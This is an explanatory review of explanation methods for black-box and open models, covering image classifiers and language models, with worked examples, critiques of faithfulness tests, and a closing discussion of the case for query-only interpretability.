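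Agarwal and colleagues compared SmoothGrad and C-LIME on small networks trained on three datasets with 2 to 15 features, one artificial and two real (company bankruptcies and online shopping). The two methods gave nearly the same scores from about 100 samples onwards, far fewer than the bounds require. They needed fewer samples to agree when the noise was smaller or the network was more accurate.

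Ordinary LIME and KernelSHAP remove features completely, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. They differ from SmoothGrad because they change the input differently, and having gradients wouldn't change what they measure. Integrated gradients uses derivatives, but it too measures contributions relative to a baseline.

### Integrated gradients without gradients

An estimated gradient also saturates where the true gradient does. For this reason Cai and Wunder (2024), in *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting*, estimate integrated gradients instead of the plain gradient. Their method, GEEX, could estimate the gradient separately at many points on the line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, but it then has to divide its queries between more points and better estimates at each point. They avoid this choice by using every query at a different point:

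1. Pick a random position $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and take the point that lies this far along the line from the baseline to the input.
2. Add random noise $\varepsilon$ and query the model on the result.
3. Multiply the output by $\varepsilon/\sigma^2$.
4. Repeat, average the products, and multiply each feature's average by its distance from the baseline.

In symbols, with $n$ queries,

$$\text{GEEX}_i(x) = \frac{x_i - x'_i}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} f\big(x' + \alpha_j(x - x') + \varepsilon_j\big)\, \frac{\varepsilon_{ji}}{\sigma^2}$$

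Queries at one point also help estimate the gradient at neighbouring points, because the gradient usually changes little between them. The method also uses noise in pairs, $\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$, which cancels the part of the output that both queries share.

Cai and Wunder prove that GEEX has several properties of integrated gradients in the limit of many queries. The scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline. If the input and baseline differ in only one feature and their outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. Features that the model ignores get a score of zero. Models that compute the same function get the same scores, and the scores for a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of each model's scores.

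The proof that GEEX scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$ drops terms that don't always vanish. At any fixed noise level, GEEX explains the blurred model $f_\sigma$, so its scores add up to $f_\sigma(x) - f_\sigma(x')$. For $f = x^3$, blurring gives $x^3 + 3\sigma^2 x$. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the output rises by 1, but the GEEX score converges to 1.27 for $\sigma = 0.3$ and to 4 for $\sigma = 1$, the two noise levels in Cai and Wunder's experiments. Lowering the noise removes this error, but adding queries doesn't.

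They compared methods with a deletion test, which measures how far the model's confidence falls when pixels are removed. Each query-only method had 5,000 queries per image. The table gives the results with removed pixels set to their baseline values, and higher scores are better. "Estimated gradient" is the noise formula on its own.

| Method | Access | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
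| SmoothGrad | Gradients | 0.884 | 0.840 | 0.378 |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | 0.943 | 0.928 | 0.881 |
| Estimated gradient | Queries | 0.883 | 0.838 | 0.381 |
| GEEX | Queries | 0.947 | 0.935 | 0.795 |
| RISE | Queries | 0.910 | 0.893 | 0.766 |
| LIME | Queries | 0.865 | 0.817 | 0.693 |
| Random order | None | 0.309 | 0.357 | 0.400 |

The estimated gradient scores almost the same as SmoothGrad in every column, including the last, where both do worse than a random order. Integrated gradients and GEEX also score alike on the small images. In this test, scores depended more on what a method measured than on whether it had access to gradients.

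GEEX beat LIME and RISE on all three collections, and still did when Cai and Wunder replaced removed pixels with random values. It also slightly beat integrated gradients on the two collections of small images, which have 784 inputs per image. Cai and Wunder attribute this to GEEX's denser coverage of the path. On the ImageNet photographs, which have 268,203 inputs each, GEEX did worse than integrated gradients, but the gap narrowed as the number of queries increased.

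The ImageNet column overstates how well integrated gradients and GEEX perform. The baseline was a blurred copy of the photograph, so replacing a pixel with its baseline value changes almost nothing in a smooth area such as the sky. Both methods multiply by the distance from the baseline, which automatically gives such pixels low scores. When pixels were replaced with random values instead, SmoothGrad scored 0.856, much closer to integrated gradients at 0.916. GEEX scored 0.906, and the estimated gradient scored 0.729, well below SmoothGrad.

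For ImageNet, Cai and Wunder also blurred the noise so that neighbouring pixels changed together, a softer version of grouping them into patches. They acknowledge that this breaks their proofs' assumption of independent noise. If the noise has covariance $\Sigma$, the average of output times noise approximates $\Sigma \nabla f$, so blurring the noise produces a blurred estimate of the gradient.

### The copy has the same flaw

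More queries bring an estimate closer to the gradient, including the part of the gradient that real data don't determine. The forecasting models $f_1$ and $f_3$ make the same prediction for every real input, but finite differences and random noise recover their different gradients, $(0, 1)$ and $(-0.25, 1.5)$. Both methods can do this only because they query inputs off the line of real data, so an explanation isn't more realistic just because it was computed without access to derivatives.

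These unrealistic directions also account for most of the queries. If the CIFAR-10 photographs lay on a flat 216-dimensional surface in their 3,072-dimensional input space, estimating the gradient with a 10 per cent error would take 307,300 random samples in all directions, but only 21,700 along the surface. Someone who could generate realistic variations of an image could therefore save queries and avoid unrealistic inputs.

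### Using a diffusion model to choose the queries

In *Derivative-Free Diffusion Manifold-Constrained Gradient for Unified XAI*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2024) get such variations from a diffusion model. Their method, FreeMCG, combines the diffusion model with an idea from ensemble Kalman methods, which compare many candidate solutions and use the differences between them in place of derivatives (Kovachki and Stuart, 2018, *Ensemble Kalman Inversion*).

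Let $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(K)}$ be variations of an image, with average $\bar x$ and average output $\bar f$. If they are close together, then

$$\nabla f \cdot (x^{(k)} - \bar x) \approx f(x^{(k)}) - \bar f$$

an approximation that *Interacting Langevin Diffusions* (2019) calls common in ensemble Kalman methods. Multiplying both sides by $x^{(k)} - \bar x$ and averaging over the variations gives

$$C \nabla f \approx \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} (x^{(k)} - \bar x)\big(f(x^{(k)}) - \bar f\big)$$

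where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the variations. This is the same relationship as with the blurred noise, but the variations are now meant to be realistic images. FreeMCG computes the right side as follows:

1. Add noise to the image, at seven levels between 10 and 70 per cent of the diffusion model's range, with 100 noisy copies at each level.
2. Let the diffusion model remove the noise from each copy in a single step.
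3. Query the classifier on the 700 cleaned images.
4. Multiply each image's difference from the average image by its output's difference from the average output, and average the products.

FreeMCG uses a weighted sum of the logits of all classes as the output $f$. If the classifier gives four classes the probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and we want to explain the first, the weights are 0.3, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1. These weights make $\nabla f$ the gradient of the explained class's log-probability. A shift common to all logits doesn't affect this gradient, so log-probabilities can replace the logits if the service returns a probability for every class.

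Even with perfectly realistic variations, the method can't show which measurement each of the two forecasting models uses. If the real inputs $(1, 0.5)$ and $(3, 1.5)$ serve as variations of $(2, 1)$, both models output 0.5 and 1.5 for them, so the average product is $(0.5, 0.25)$ for both. The projected gradient is also the same for both models.

With more than one tangent direction, the covariance matrix removes the normal directions but also scales each tangent direction by its variance, so the result is no longer a plain projection, as the proof in the supplement to the 2025 conference version shows. Suppose that a classifier is three times as sensitive to the pose of a dog's head as to the lighting, but the variations have nine times as much variance in lighting as in pose. FreeMCG then gives lighting three times the score of pose.

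### How much of the explanation comes from the diffusion model?

Kim and colleagues tested FreeMCG on a ResNet-50 for ImageNet and another for chest X-rays, using the ROAD deletion test. The classifiers' performance fell faster with FreeMCG than with the plain gradient, gradient × input or integrated gradients. But three query-only methods that remove parts of the image, including SHAP and RISE, did better than FreeMCG. Kim and colleagues argue that a test based on removal favours such methods. Song and colleagues found that ROAD also favours blurry maps, so it may favour FreeMCG over the grainier gradient maps.

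FreeMCG explains an image with 196,608 inputs using only 700 queries. The diffusion model makes this possible by ruling out most directions in advance, but this also limits what the explanation can contain. If every variation the diffusion model generates leaves a watermark unchanged, the watermark's pixels get a score of zero, however much the classifier relies on them.

The variations aren't guaranteed to be realistic either. Kim and colleagues justify removing the noise in a single step by assuming that realistic images form a nearly flat surface around the original, and say the approximation is good up to moderate noise. At high noise levels, a single step produces something like an average of many possible images, which tends to be blurry. These variations may also be too far from the original for the linear approximation to hold.

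Counterfactuals, which are images altered to change the classifier's answer, give the clearest evidence of the diffusion model's influence. Kim and colleagues made them by repeatedly moving images in the direction of the FreeMCG estimate, then compared the results with those of two methods that use both true gradients and diffusion models. They ran one of these methods, DVCE, without its optional support from an adversarially robust classifier. The table gives the share of 1,000 ImageNet images for which the classifier switched to the intended class, and scores from a study with 158 people.

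| Method | Access | Classifier switched | Visible change | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVCE | Gradients | 85.8% | 2.38 | 2.77 |
| LDCE | Gradients | 61.7% | 2.59 | 2.59 |
| FreeMCG | Queries | 51.5% | 3.74 | 3.13 |

People saw the largest changes in FreeMCG's images, but the classifier kept its answer or chose an unintended class for almost half of them. Kim and colleagues argue that the other methods are poor explanations because they often fool the classifier without changing anything meaningful, and that FreeMCG's changes can be informative even when the answer stays the same. But if a person sees a cheetah turn into a tiger and the classifier doesn't label it a tiger, the image reveals more about what the diffusion model can draw than about what would change the classifier's answer. The share also depends on a setting that pulls the image back towards the original. In a test on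 100 images, it ranged from 65 per cent without this pull to 28 per cent with the strongest pull tested.

On chest X-rays, FreeMCG changed the answer from a disease to "normal" in 99.2 per cent of cases, slightly more often than DVCE. When it altered X-rays of patients with enlarged hearts, the hearts became smaller and the ribs more distinct. Kim and colleagues conclude that the classifier has learned to associate visible ribs with normal X-rays. That is possible, but the diffusion model learned from the same collection of X-rays and could produce this result by itself. Suppose that heart size and rib visibility have a correlation of 0.8 among the variations, and that the classifier uses only heart size. With both features scaled to a variance of 1,

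$$C \nabla f = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The ribs score 80 per cent as high as the heart, even though the classifier ignores them. Conditional Shapley values can credit unused features for the same reason. Testing whether the classifier uses the ribs requires changing them while leaving the heart alone, even if such X-rays are rare.

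To limit the diffusion model's influence, Kim and colleagues use a version that receives no class label or text prompt, so only the classifier pushes the image towards "tiger". They also apply FreeMCG to six ImageNet classifiers and get visibly different counterfactuals for the same photograph. The diffusion model is the same each time, so the differences come from the classifiers or from the random noise in the method. Repeating the procedure with new noise would show which of the two is responsible.

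## Explaining the answers of closed language models

In 2024 Leap, an AI interpretability company, released PIZZA, a free software library that computes attributions for any language model, including closed ones such as ChatGPT. In its worked example, Mary puts an apple in a box labelled "pencils", and then John enters the room. The model has to predict what John thinks is in the box, and the prompt ends with "Answer in 1 word." John can see only the label, so the right answer is "pencils", but GPT-3.5 got it wrong.

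PIZZA altered the prompt piece by piece and measured how much the answer changed. It scores tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Part of the prompt | Scores of its tokens |
|---|---|
| "Mary puts an apple" | 0.32, 0.25, 0.15, 0.36 |
| "pencils" (split into "pen", "cil" and "s") | 0.09 each |
| "enters the room" | 0.03 each |
| "in the box", in the question | 0.30, 0.13, 0.15 |
| "Answer in 1 word" | 0.14, 0.26, 0.27, 0.31 |

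Leap concluded that the request for a one-word answer mattered more than the contents of the box. When Leap changed the request, GPT-3.5 gave a better answer, possibly because a one-word limit prevents the model from writing out its reasoning first.

The successful edit compares two prompts that a person might really send, so it is fairly good evidence that the request affected this answer. Repeated trials would strengthen that evidence, because GPT-3.5 can answer the same prompt differently each time.

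The edit provides much less evidence about the scores. "Apple" has the highest score, and the request exceeds it only if one adds up the scores of its four tokens, which gives 0.98. Someone who suspected that one-word answers cause mistakes would have made the same edit without any scores. The low score of "pencils" may also explain the error better, since the right answer depends on the label.

### Text has no small steps

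A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for that token. Gradient explanations of text rely on small changes in those numbers. Slightly brightening one pixel of a photograph still leaves a photograph, but slightly changing the embedding of "apple" produces a list of numbers that is not the embedding of any word.

A toy example shows how little the model's behaviour on text says about such steps. Suppose that an embedding is a single number, with 1 for "fine", 2 for "good" and 3 for "superb", and that a model rates a review by

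$$f(e) = e + c \sin(2\pi e)$$

The sine is zero at every whole number, so $c$ does not affect the rating of any real word. But the derivative at each word is $1 + 2\pi c$, which is 1 for $c = 0$, about 7.3 for $c = 1$ and about −5.3 for $c = -1$. Replacing "good" with "superb" raises the rating by 1 in all three models.

The data for the two forecasting models lay on a line, which gave one realistic direction, and the models' derivatives along it agreed. Texts are isolated points in embedding space, so they have no such direction, and every derivative describes a step away from all possible text. Real networks are probably much smoother than this toy model, so their gradients may still be informative, but this has to be tested.

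Methods that recover gradients from queries add a little noise to the input. They don't work through an interface that accepts only text, because text inputs are isolated points and can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. Someone who can only query a language model therefore can't obtain its gradient, though the gradient would describe how the model responds to inputs that no user of the interface can send.

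The alternative is to make larger changes that produce real text. Deleting "apple" from the puzzle leaves a prompt in which Mary "puts an in the box", which hardly anyone would type. *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema et al., 2025) warns that swapping even one token can take a text outside what the model was trained on. Deleting a larger unit often does less damage. The puzzle is just as natural without "Answer in 1 word.", for example. But deleting a whole sentence isn't always safe. Without the sentence about John, "he" in the question could refer only to Mary.

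### Searching a prompt from large pieces to small

The simplest version of PIZZA changes one token at a time, which takes one query per token, or about a quarter fewer if it changes whole words. Leap also offers hierarchical perturbation, which works more like a binary search:

1. Split the prompt into large overlapping chunks.
2. Remove or replace each chunk in turn and measure how much the answer changes.
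3. Keep the chunks whose score is above a threshold, by default the midpoint between the lowest and highest scores.
4. Split these into smaller chunks and repeat.

Suppose that a prompt has 1,024 tokens, only one of them matters, and the chunks are halves that don't overlap. The search takes ten rounds of two queries each, or 20 queries instead of 1,024. If every token matters, so no chunk can be dropped, the rounds take 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 queries, or 2,046 altogether. Overlapping chunks require more queries, and Leap gives a worst case of four queries per token or more. The number of queries depends on how many tokens matter, which nobody knows in advance.

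The search can also miss text that affects the prediction. If a chunk contains "the food was superb but the service was awful", removing all of it may barely change a model's assessment of the restaurant, because the two halves cancel out. The search then drops the chunk without testing its parts. Like occlusion, it can also miss two chunks that give the same information.

The scores in the puzzle seem to come from such a search. Nine consecutive tokens, from "box is labelled" to "John", each score 0.09, and the next nine each score 0.03. The method probably scored each stretch as a single chunk. If so, the 0.09 applies to the whole stretch, not to the word "pencils". Leap also had to divide the prompt with the tokeniser of GPT-2, an older open model, so the pieces it scored may not be the ones GPT-3.5 processed.

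### Turning an answer into a number

LIME and Shapley values need a model whose output is a number, but a language model's output is text. In *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) use the term "scalarizer" for a function that converts text into a number. Their framework, MExGen, explains answers that depend on a supplied text, as a summary depends on the article it summarizes.

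If the model's probabilities are available, the natural choice is the average log-probability of the original answer. For an answer $y$ of $\ell$ tokens and an altered prompt $x$,

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{\ell} \sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

Suppose the answer has two tokens, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8, and deleting a sentence lowers the first probability to 0.1. $S$ then falls from −0.46 to −1.26, so the sentence's score is 0.80.

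This requires more than many interfaces provide. The altered prompt may make the original answer very unlikely, so an interface that lists only the few most probable tokens may omit tokens in that answer. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used one commercial service that returned only text. Another let them compute the log-probability of a given text under Granite-3.3, a small model from IBM, but they couldn't reliably get log-probabilities from DeepSeek-V3. The weights of these models are public, so access depends on the service as well as the model.

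When only the model's text output is available, MExGen obtains a new answer to each altered prompt and measures how similar it is to the original answer. One scalarizer compares embeddings of the two answers, another matches them token by token, and a third uses a separate model to judge whether one follows from the other. These scores measure similarity, not correctness. In an illustration by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, the original answer is that Beyoncé "was born and raised in Houston", and the new answer that she "was born in Houston" scores only 0.4, although it names the same city.

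The choice of scalarizer affects the explanation. For summaries by a small model, the rankings from different text-only scalarizers correlated at 0.68 to 0.95 with one another, but only at 0.43 to 0.58 with the ranking from log-probabilities. Log-probabilities also gave good explanations whichever scalarizer the test used to measure changes in the answer, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend them where they are available.

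People didn't share this preference. In a study with 88 machine-learning practitioners, 57 per cent thought that a text-only scalarizer better explained how the model had produced a summary, and 35 per cent chose log-probabilities. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that explanations may sometimes be no worse without access to probabilities. But the participants could judge only which highlights looked more plausible.

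### Keeping the number of queries down

MExGen also works from large units to small ones, but its units follow the grammar. It scores sentences first, then splits only the highest-scoring ones into phrases or words. It offers three ways to compute the scores:

- Leave-one-out deletes one unit at a time, as occlusion does.
- A constrained form of LIME deletes at most two or three units at once and uses about five or ten queries per unit. (Monteiro Paes and colleagues call it C-LIME, but it is unrelated to the continuous LIME of the same name.)
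- A local form of Shapley values considers only deletions among a unit's close neighbours.

In all three, the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of units. For an article of 32 sentences with eight phrases each, scoring all 256 phrases at five queries each would take 1,280 queries. MExGen can instead use 32 queries to find the top quarter of the sentences, then score the 64 phrases in them together with the other 24 sentences. At five queries each, these 88 units take 440 more queries, for a total of 472.

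Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the rankings by deleting the highest-ranked units until a fifth of the text was gone and measuring how far the answer moved from the original as they did so. The table gives the area under the resulting curve for four of their eight combinations of task and model. Higher values are better, but they can be compared only within a row. The comparison method, PartitionSHAP, comes from the shap package and was allowed at least as many queries as their own method.

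| Task | Model | Leave-one-out | Constrained LIME | Local Shapley | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (XSUM) | DistilBART | 13.1 | 13.6 | 13.8 | 9.4 |
| News summaries (XSUM) | Llama-3-8B | 22.1 | 22.4 | 22.2 | 20.2 |
| News summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | Flan-UL2 | 32.1 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 33.2 |
| Questions (SQuAD) | Llama-3-8B | 54.9 | 56.4 | 57.0 | 38.5 |

MExGen did better in all of the eight combinations except the Flan-UL2 row. Leave-one-out was nearly as good as the more elaborate methods. That may be partly because the test favors methods that work the way it does. The test and the methods both delete text and, in this comparison, measure the change with the same scalarizer.

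A user could also ask the model why it gave an answer. Leap objects that the reply answers a new question and may have little to do with what caused the first answer. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested this by asking models to rank the parts of an article by their importance to a summary. On XSUM, Granite-3.3's own ranking scored 9.5, compared with 18.9 for constrained LIME with log-probabilities. With a text-only scalarizer, the gap was smaller, at 12.4 versus 15.4. It was smaller still for the much larger DeepSeek-V3, at 10.5 versus 12.7 on XSUM and 13.5 versus 14.1 on CNN/Daily Mail. Larger models may therefore be better at ranking what influenced them, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

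MExGen deletes units without replacing them. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also tried having another model fill each gap with a word that fits the sentence, which should make the text more realistic, but they have found no measurable benefit so far.

### When the same prompt gives different answers

Language models usually sample each token according to its probability, so two answers to the same prompt can differ. If a model answers the puzzle with "apple" 60 per cent of the time and "pencils" 40 per cent, two answers to the unchanged prompt will differ 48 per cent of the time. Someone who removes a comma and compares one answer before with one answer after will see a change just as often, even if the comma has no effect.

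Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, therefore compare whole distributions of answers. For each word in a prompt, their method works as follows:

1. Collect 40 answers to the original prompt.
2. Replace the word with a close synonym and collect 40 answers to the new prompt.
3. Convert every answer into an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings are close together.
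4. Compute how far apart the two sets of answers are, allowing for the variation within each set.
5. Shuffle all 80 answers between the two sets several hundred times, and count how often chance alone produces a distance this large.
6. Repeat with a few other synonyms and average the results.

The distance in step 4 is the energy distance. If $Y$ and $Y'$ are random answers to the original and altered prompts, and $d$ measures how different two answers are,

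$$E = 2\,\mathbb{E}\,d(Y, Y') - \mathbb{E}\,d(Y_1, Y_2) - \mathbb{E}\,d(Y'_1, Y'_2)$$

where $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are two separate answers to the same prompt. Let $d$ be 0 for identical answers and 1 for different ones. Removing the comma leaves all three averages at 0.48, so $E$ is zero. If another edit reduces the share of "apple" from 60 to 20 per cent, the averages are 0.56, 0.48 and 0.32, and $E$ is $1.12 - 0.80 = 0.32$.

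The method requires many queries. One of the example prompts describes an insider-trading case in 32 words, and with three synonyms per word, the method needs 3,880 answers from the model.

Synonyms are the closest that Rauba and colleagues can get to the infinitely small step in the definition of a derivative. Synonyms keep the text fairly natural, but some are much closer to the original word than others. The list for the insider-trading prompt includes "utilizing" for "using", but also "market manipulation" for "trading" and "her" for "his". The definition of sensitivity divides the change in the answers by the size of the step, but the algorithm doesn't, so a word can score highly just because its synonyms are further from it. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that reliable neighbours are hard to find.

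A word can also be essential and still get a low score. If a doctor's note says "swollen" and the model would give the same diagnosis for "puffy", swapping the two words changes nothing, but deleting "swollen" might change the diagnosis. The method measures sensitivity to wording, much as a gradient measures sensitivity to small changes in a pixel, which suits some audits well. In one illustration, a model's legal advice was sensitive to the name of the person involved, and replacing one name with another produces a realistic prompt.

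In a medical example, none of the five most influential words had a statistically significant effect. Rauba and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model is stable, but 40 answers per prompt might also be too few to detect a modest effect.

### Explaining a closed model through an open one

Querying a closed model hundreds or thousands of times per explanation can be expensive. In *RoPE-LIME*, Picov and Goru (2026) query the closed model only once and send the remaining queries to a smaller open model that they run themselves. Their experiments use Qwen-8B in place of OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini.

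The closed model answers the original prompt. RoPE-LIME then masks different combinations of parts of the prompt, and each time an open model computes the probability of the closed model's answer. A weighted linear regression, as in LIME, converts these results into a score for each part. Because the open model provides exact probabilities, the method avoids random variation between answers and doesn't need a text-only scalarizer.

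The only information this calculation takes from the closed model is its answer. Suppose two closed models both advise against a loan, one because of the applicant's debts and the other because of the applicant's name. If their answers have identical wording, RoPE-LIME gives the same explanation for both. If names don't affect the open model's output, neither explanation will mention the name.

This would matter less if different language models relied on the same words. Rauba and colleagues compared how seven models ranked the words of a prompt by influence. The correlation was 0.14 between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, −0.07 between GPT-4 and Llama-3-8B, and at most 0.44 for any pair. These figures may exaggerate the differences, because rankings made up mostly of small, noisy effects would correlate poorly even between two runs of the same model. Still, they give no reason to assume that Qwen-8B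 and gpt-4o-mini use a prompt in the same way.

Picov and Goru's tests can't settle the matter, because they compare the scores with human labels. Picov and Goru marked the five words they considered most influential in each of 50 general-knowledge questions. They compared RoPE-LIME with gSMILE, the method it extends, which queries the closed model for every altered prompt. Both methods used 60 altered prompts per question.

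| Method | Model that responds to the altered prompts | Agreement with labels (F1) | Labelled word outranks another word |
|---|---|---|---|
| gSMILE | gpt-4o-mini | 0.368 | 43% |
| RoPE-LIME | Qwen-8B | 0.508 | 56% |

A random ranking would score 50 per cent in the last column, so RoPE-LIME was only slightly better than chance and gSMILE was worse. Picov and Goru conclude that faithful explanations don't require repeated queries to the closed model. But gSMILE's low score may mean either that it describes gpt-4o-mini badly or that it correctly shows gpt-4o-mini relied on words that people would not have picked.

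RoPE-LIME did better on questions with supporting paragraphs, where the labels mark the sentences that contain the answer. With two or three sentences to choose from, its F1 score was 0.927, compared with 0.848 for deleting one sentence at a time. With nine to eleven sentences, the scores were 0.455 and 0.272. Masking several sentences at once therefore helps to find relevant evidence, which is useful regardless of which model used it.

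*Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) proposes agreement with relevant words as a proxy for a model's reliability. It reports a correlation of 0.994 between published accuracy and one measure of agreement, but across only three models. If accuracy and agreement were unrelated, three models would still show a correlation that strong, positive or negative, about 7 per cent of the time.

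### Gradients for those who have the weights

A developer with access to the weights doesn't need a stand-in, and gradients are cheap to compute. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, propose three gradient methods made for language models. Let $x_t$ be the embedding of token $t$ and $h$ the final list of numbers from which the model computes its logits. The influence of the token is

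$$\text{influence}_t = \left\| v^\top \frac{\partial h}{\partial x_t} \right\|$$

This is the most that a small step of fixed length in the token's embedding could move $h$ in the direction $v$, per unit of step. The three methods differ in their choice of $v$:

- Semantic Scope uses the direction that raises the logit of one chosen word.
- Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small step changes the probabilities of all possible next words the most.
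- Temperature Scope uses the direction of $h$ itself, which controls how confident the model is.

Each explanation takes a single backward pass. In one example on a modest graphics card, the backward pass took 0.027 seconds and the forward pass took 0.069 seconds. In another example, Semantic Scope traced Llama-3.2's prediction that a person was "liberal" to the word "Columbia", and its prediction of "conservative" to "the South".

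Semantic Scope has the same weakness as logit gradients in image classifiers, since a shift common to all logits can change its scores. Fisher Scope avoids this because it gets its direction from a matrix that depends only on how the probabilities respond to $h$.

Liu and colleagues tested the methods on six open models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They replaced the most influential tokens with lists of zeros and measured the fall in the log-probability of the correct next word. The table gives three of the twelve combinations, and lower numbers are better. The LAMBADA task is to predict the last word of a passage.

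| Method | Llama-3.2 3B, LAMBADA | Qwen2.5 3B, LAMBADA | Gemma-3 4B, translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | −0.23 | −0.29 | −0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.69 | −1.39 | −1.34 |
| Gradient × input | −1.12 | −1.39 | −1.17 |
| Semantic Scope | −1.16 | −1.34 | −1.06 |
| Temperature Scope | −1.17 | −1.55 | −0.99 |
| Fisher Scope | −1.17 | −1.41 | −1.20 |

The best new method significantly beat the best older one in ten of the twelve combinations, often by a small margin. Integrated gradients won on translation with Gemma-3 4B, and one comparison was inconclusive.

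The much larger gap between all the gradient methods and random tokens matters more here. Real language models clearly differ from the toy model with the sine, because their response to tiny steps that match no text helps to predict what happens when a token's whole embedding is replaced with zeros. But an embedding of zeros doesn't match any word either, so this test never checks the prediction on real text. Liu and colleagues also compared their methods only with other gradient methods and random choice, not with deletion.

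### Comparing gradients and deletions on text

Ghasemi Madani and colleagues compared both families on six open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models completed facts (such as which sport LeBron James plays), completed sentences in which one word depends on another much earlier, and continued biographies. The table gives average scores on a logarithmic scale, where zero means no better than random. Their own method, Noiser, adds noise to each token's embedding and measures how much the probability of the answer falls. It uses no derivatives, but it can't run through an interface that accepts only text.

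| Method | Access | Facts | Distant words | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | Gradients | 0.59 | 2.40 | 2.04 |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | 0.48 | 2.25 | 1.78 |
| DeepLIFT | Weights | 0.52 | 2.58 | 1.89 |
| LIME | Queries | 0.44 | 0.48 | 1.54 |
| Occlusion | Queries | 0.46 | 3.01 | 3.67 |
| Noiser | Embeddings | 1.81 | 5.07 | 5.58 |

Gradient × input beat occlusion on facts and lost to it on the other two tasks. LIME did worse than occlusion on all three, so the difference between two query-only methods can be larger than the difference between the families. The middle column may be unreliable because eight of the nine older methods in the full comparison have exactly the same scores for two Gemma models of different sizes, which looks like a copying error. Without those two models, occlusion still leads integrated gradients, but only by 2.79 to 2.73.

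Ghasemi Madani and colleagues' measure of faithfulness may also favour some methods. They masked part of every token's embedding in proportion to its score, rather than deleting the top tokens. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that a method with larger scores on average then keeps more of the input, which can improve its result even if it ranks the tokens no better. This may partly explain Noiser's wide lead.

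Basu and Chakraborty (2026) show in *ICE* that even a simple test of an explanation can give opposite results depending on how it removes words. They kept the 20 per cent of tokens that an explanation ranked highest and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts. They counted how often the explanation's tokens preserved the model's answer better than a random set of the same size. A useless explanation's tokens would do so about 50 per cent of the time.

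The study compared gradients with attention weights, which measure how strongly a model's internal layers link one token to another. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, attention in Llama-3.2 won 86.4 per cent of the time with deletion but 42.6 per cent with replacement. The gradient's win rate barely changed, from 83.7 to 83.4 per cent. Attention therefore looks slightly better than the gradient with deletion but worse than chance with replacement. Such large gaps were rare, and for short texts the two methods typically differed by less than two percentage points. For long film reviews, replacement usually gave the higher figure, perhaps because deleting four fifths of a review leaves text that barely resembles a review.

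Gradients did badly overall in the deletion tests. They did worse than random tokens in 14 of 28 combinations of model and task, compared with 4 of 28 for attention, although several of these results were only just below 50 per cent. In some cases the gradient gave its highest scores to words such as "a" at the start of a sentence and little or no weight to "gorgeous". But a gradient also produced the best result in either family, 97.2 per cent for Llama-3.1 on the sentence task. How well a gradient explains a language model seems to depend heavily on the model and the task.

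Basu and Chakraborty also measured how well explanations matched the words that people had marked as important. This match had no detectable correlation with the win rate for the three models they checked. Human labels, which the tests of RoPE-LIME rely on, are therefore a doubtful substitute for a test of faithfulness.

Explanations can also be compared with random choices when a model is accessible only through an interface. Basu and Chakraborty did this for the written reasoning steps of ten such models. Removing the steps that an explanation picked out often changed the answer a great deal, which counts as a success on older benchmarks. But in 49 of 120 comparisons, the explanation passed the older test without clearly beating steps chosen at random.

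## The proposal to explain models only from outside

Customers of a closed language model use query-only methods because they have no alternative. Jessica Rumbelow, a co-founder of Leap, the company that released PIZZA, has argued that researchers should work on such methods even when they could look inside the model. The argument looks ahead to AI systems that may work differently from today's:

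1. A query-only method assumes nothing about how the system produces its answer. The system could be a neural network, a set of water-filled pipes or a person in a box with a list of instructions.
2. Other interpretability tools depend on a model's internal state or design. Adapting them to a new architecture is probably difficult, even if the new systems are still neural networks trained by gradient descent.
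3. The first dangerously capable AI may have a new architecture, and there may be little time to adapt the tools before it does harm.
4. Nobody else seemed to be doing this kind of research, so some of the field's effort should go to it.

Rumbelow was guessing about both how hard it would be to adapt tools and how likely a new architecture was, and expected people to disagree widely about the likelihood. Rumbelow also proposed giving black-box methods only a share of the research effort. Giving up gradients altogether would make sense only if they added nothing to what queries reveal or did harm.

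### Would queries outlast a new architecture?

One reply to Rumbelow was that a method can use a model's internals and still carry over to new architectures, as gradient explanations already have. Simonyan and colleagues computed them for convolutional image networks in 2013, and Liu and colleagues computed them for language models in 2026. The networks were very different, but the derivative means the same thing in both. It requires only that the output vary smoothly with the input or, for text, with the embeddings. Methods that rely on particular components are harder to adapt. Class activation maps, for example, need a convolutional network's feature maps.

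Researchers also had to adapt query-only methods to language models, because these methods assume a lot about a model's inputs and outputs, though nothing about its architecture. Occlusion and LIME were ready to use on classifiers that return a number. For language models, researchers had to decide how to divide a prompt, how to turn an answer into a number and how to separate an edit's effect from random variation. New kinds of systems could raise similar problems. For example, an AI agent that spends an hour reading files and running programs has no single prompt to perturb, and a LIME explanation with 1,000 samples would take 1,000 hours of running time.

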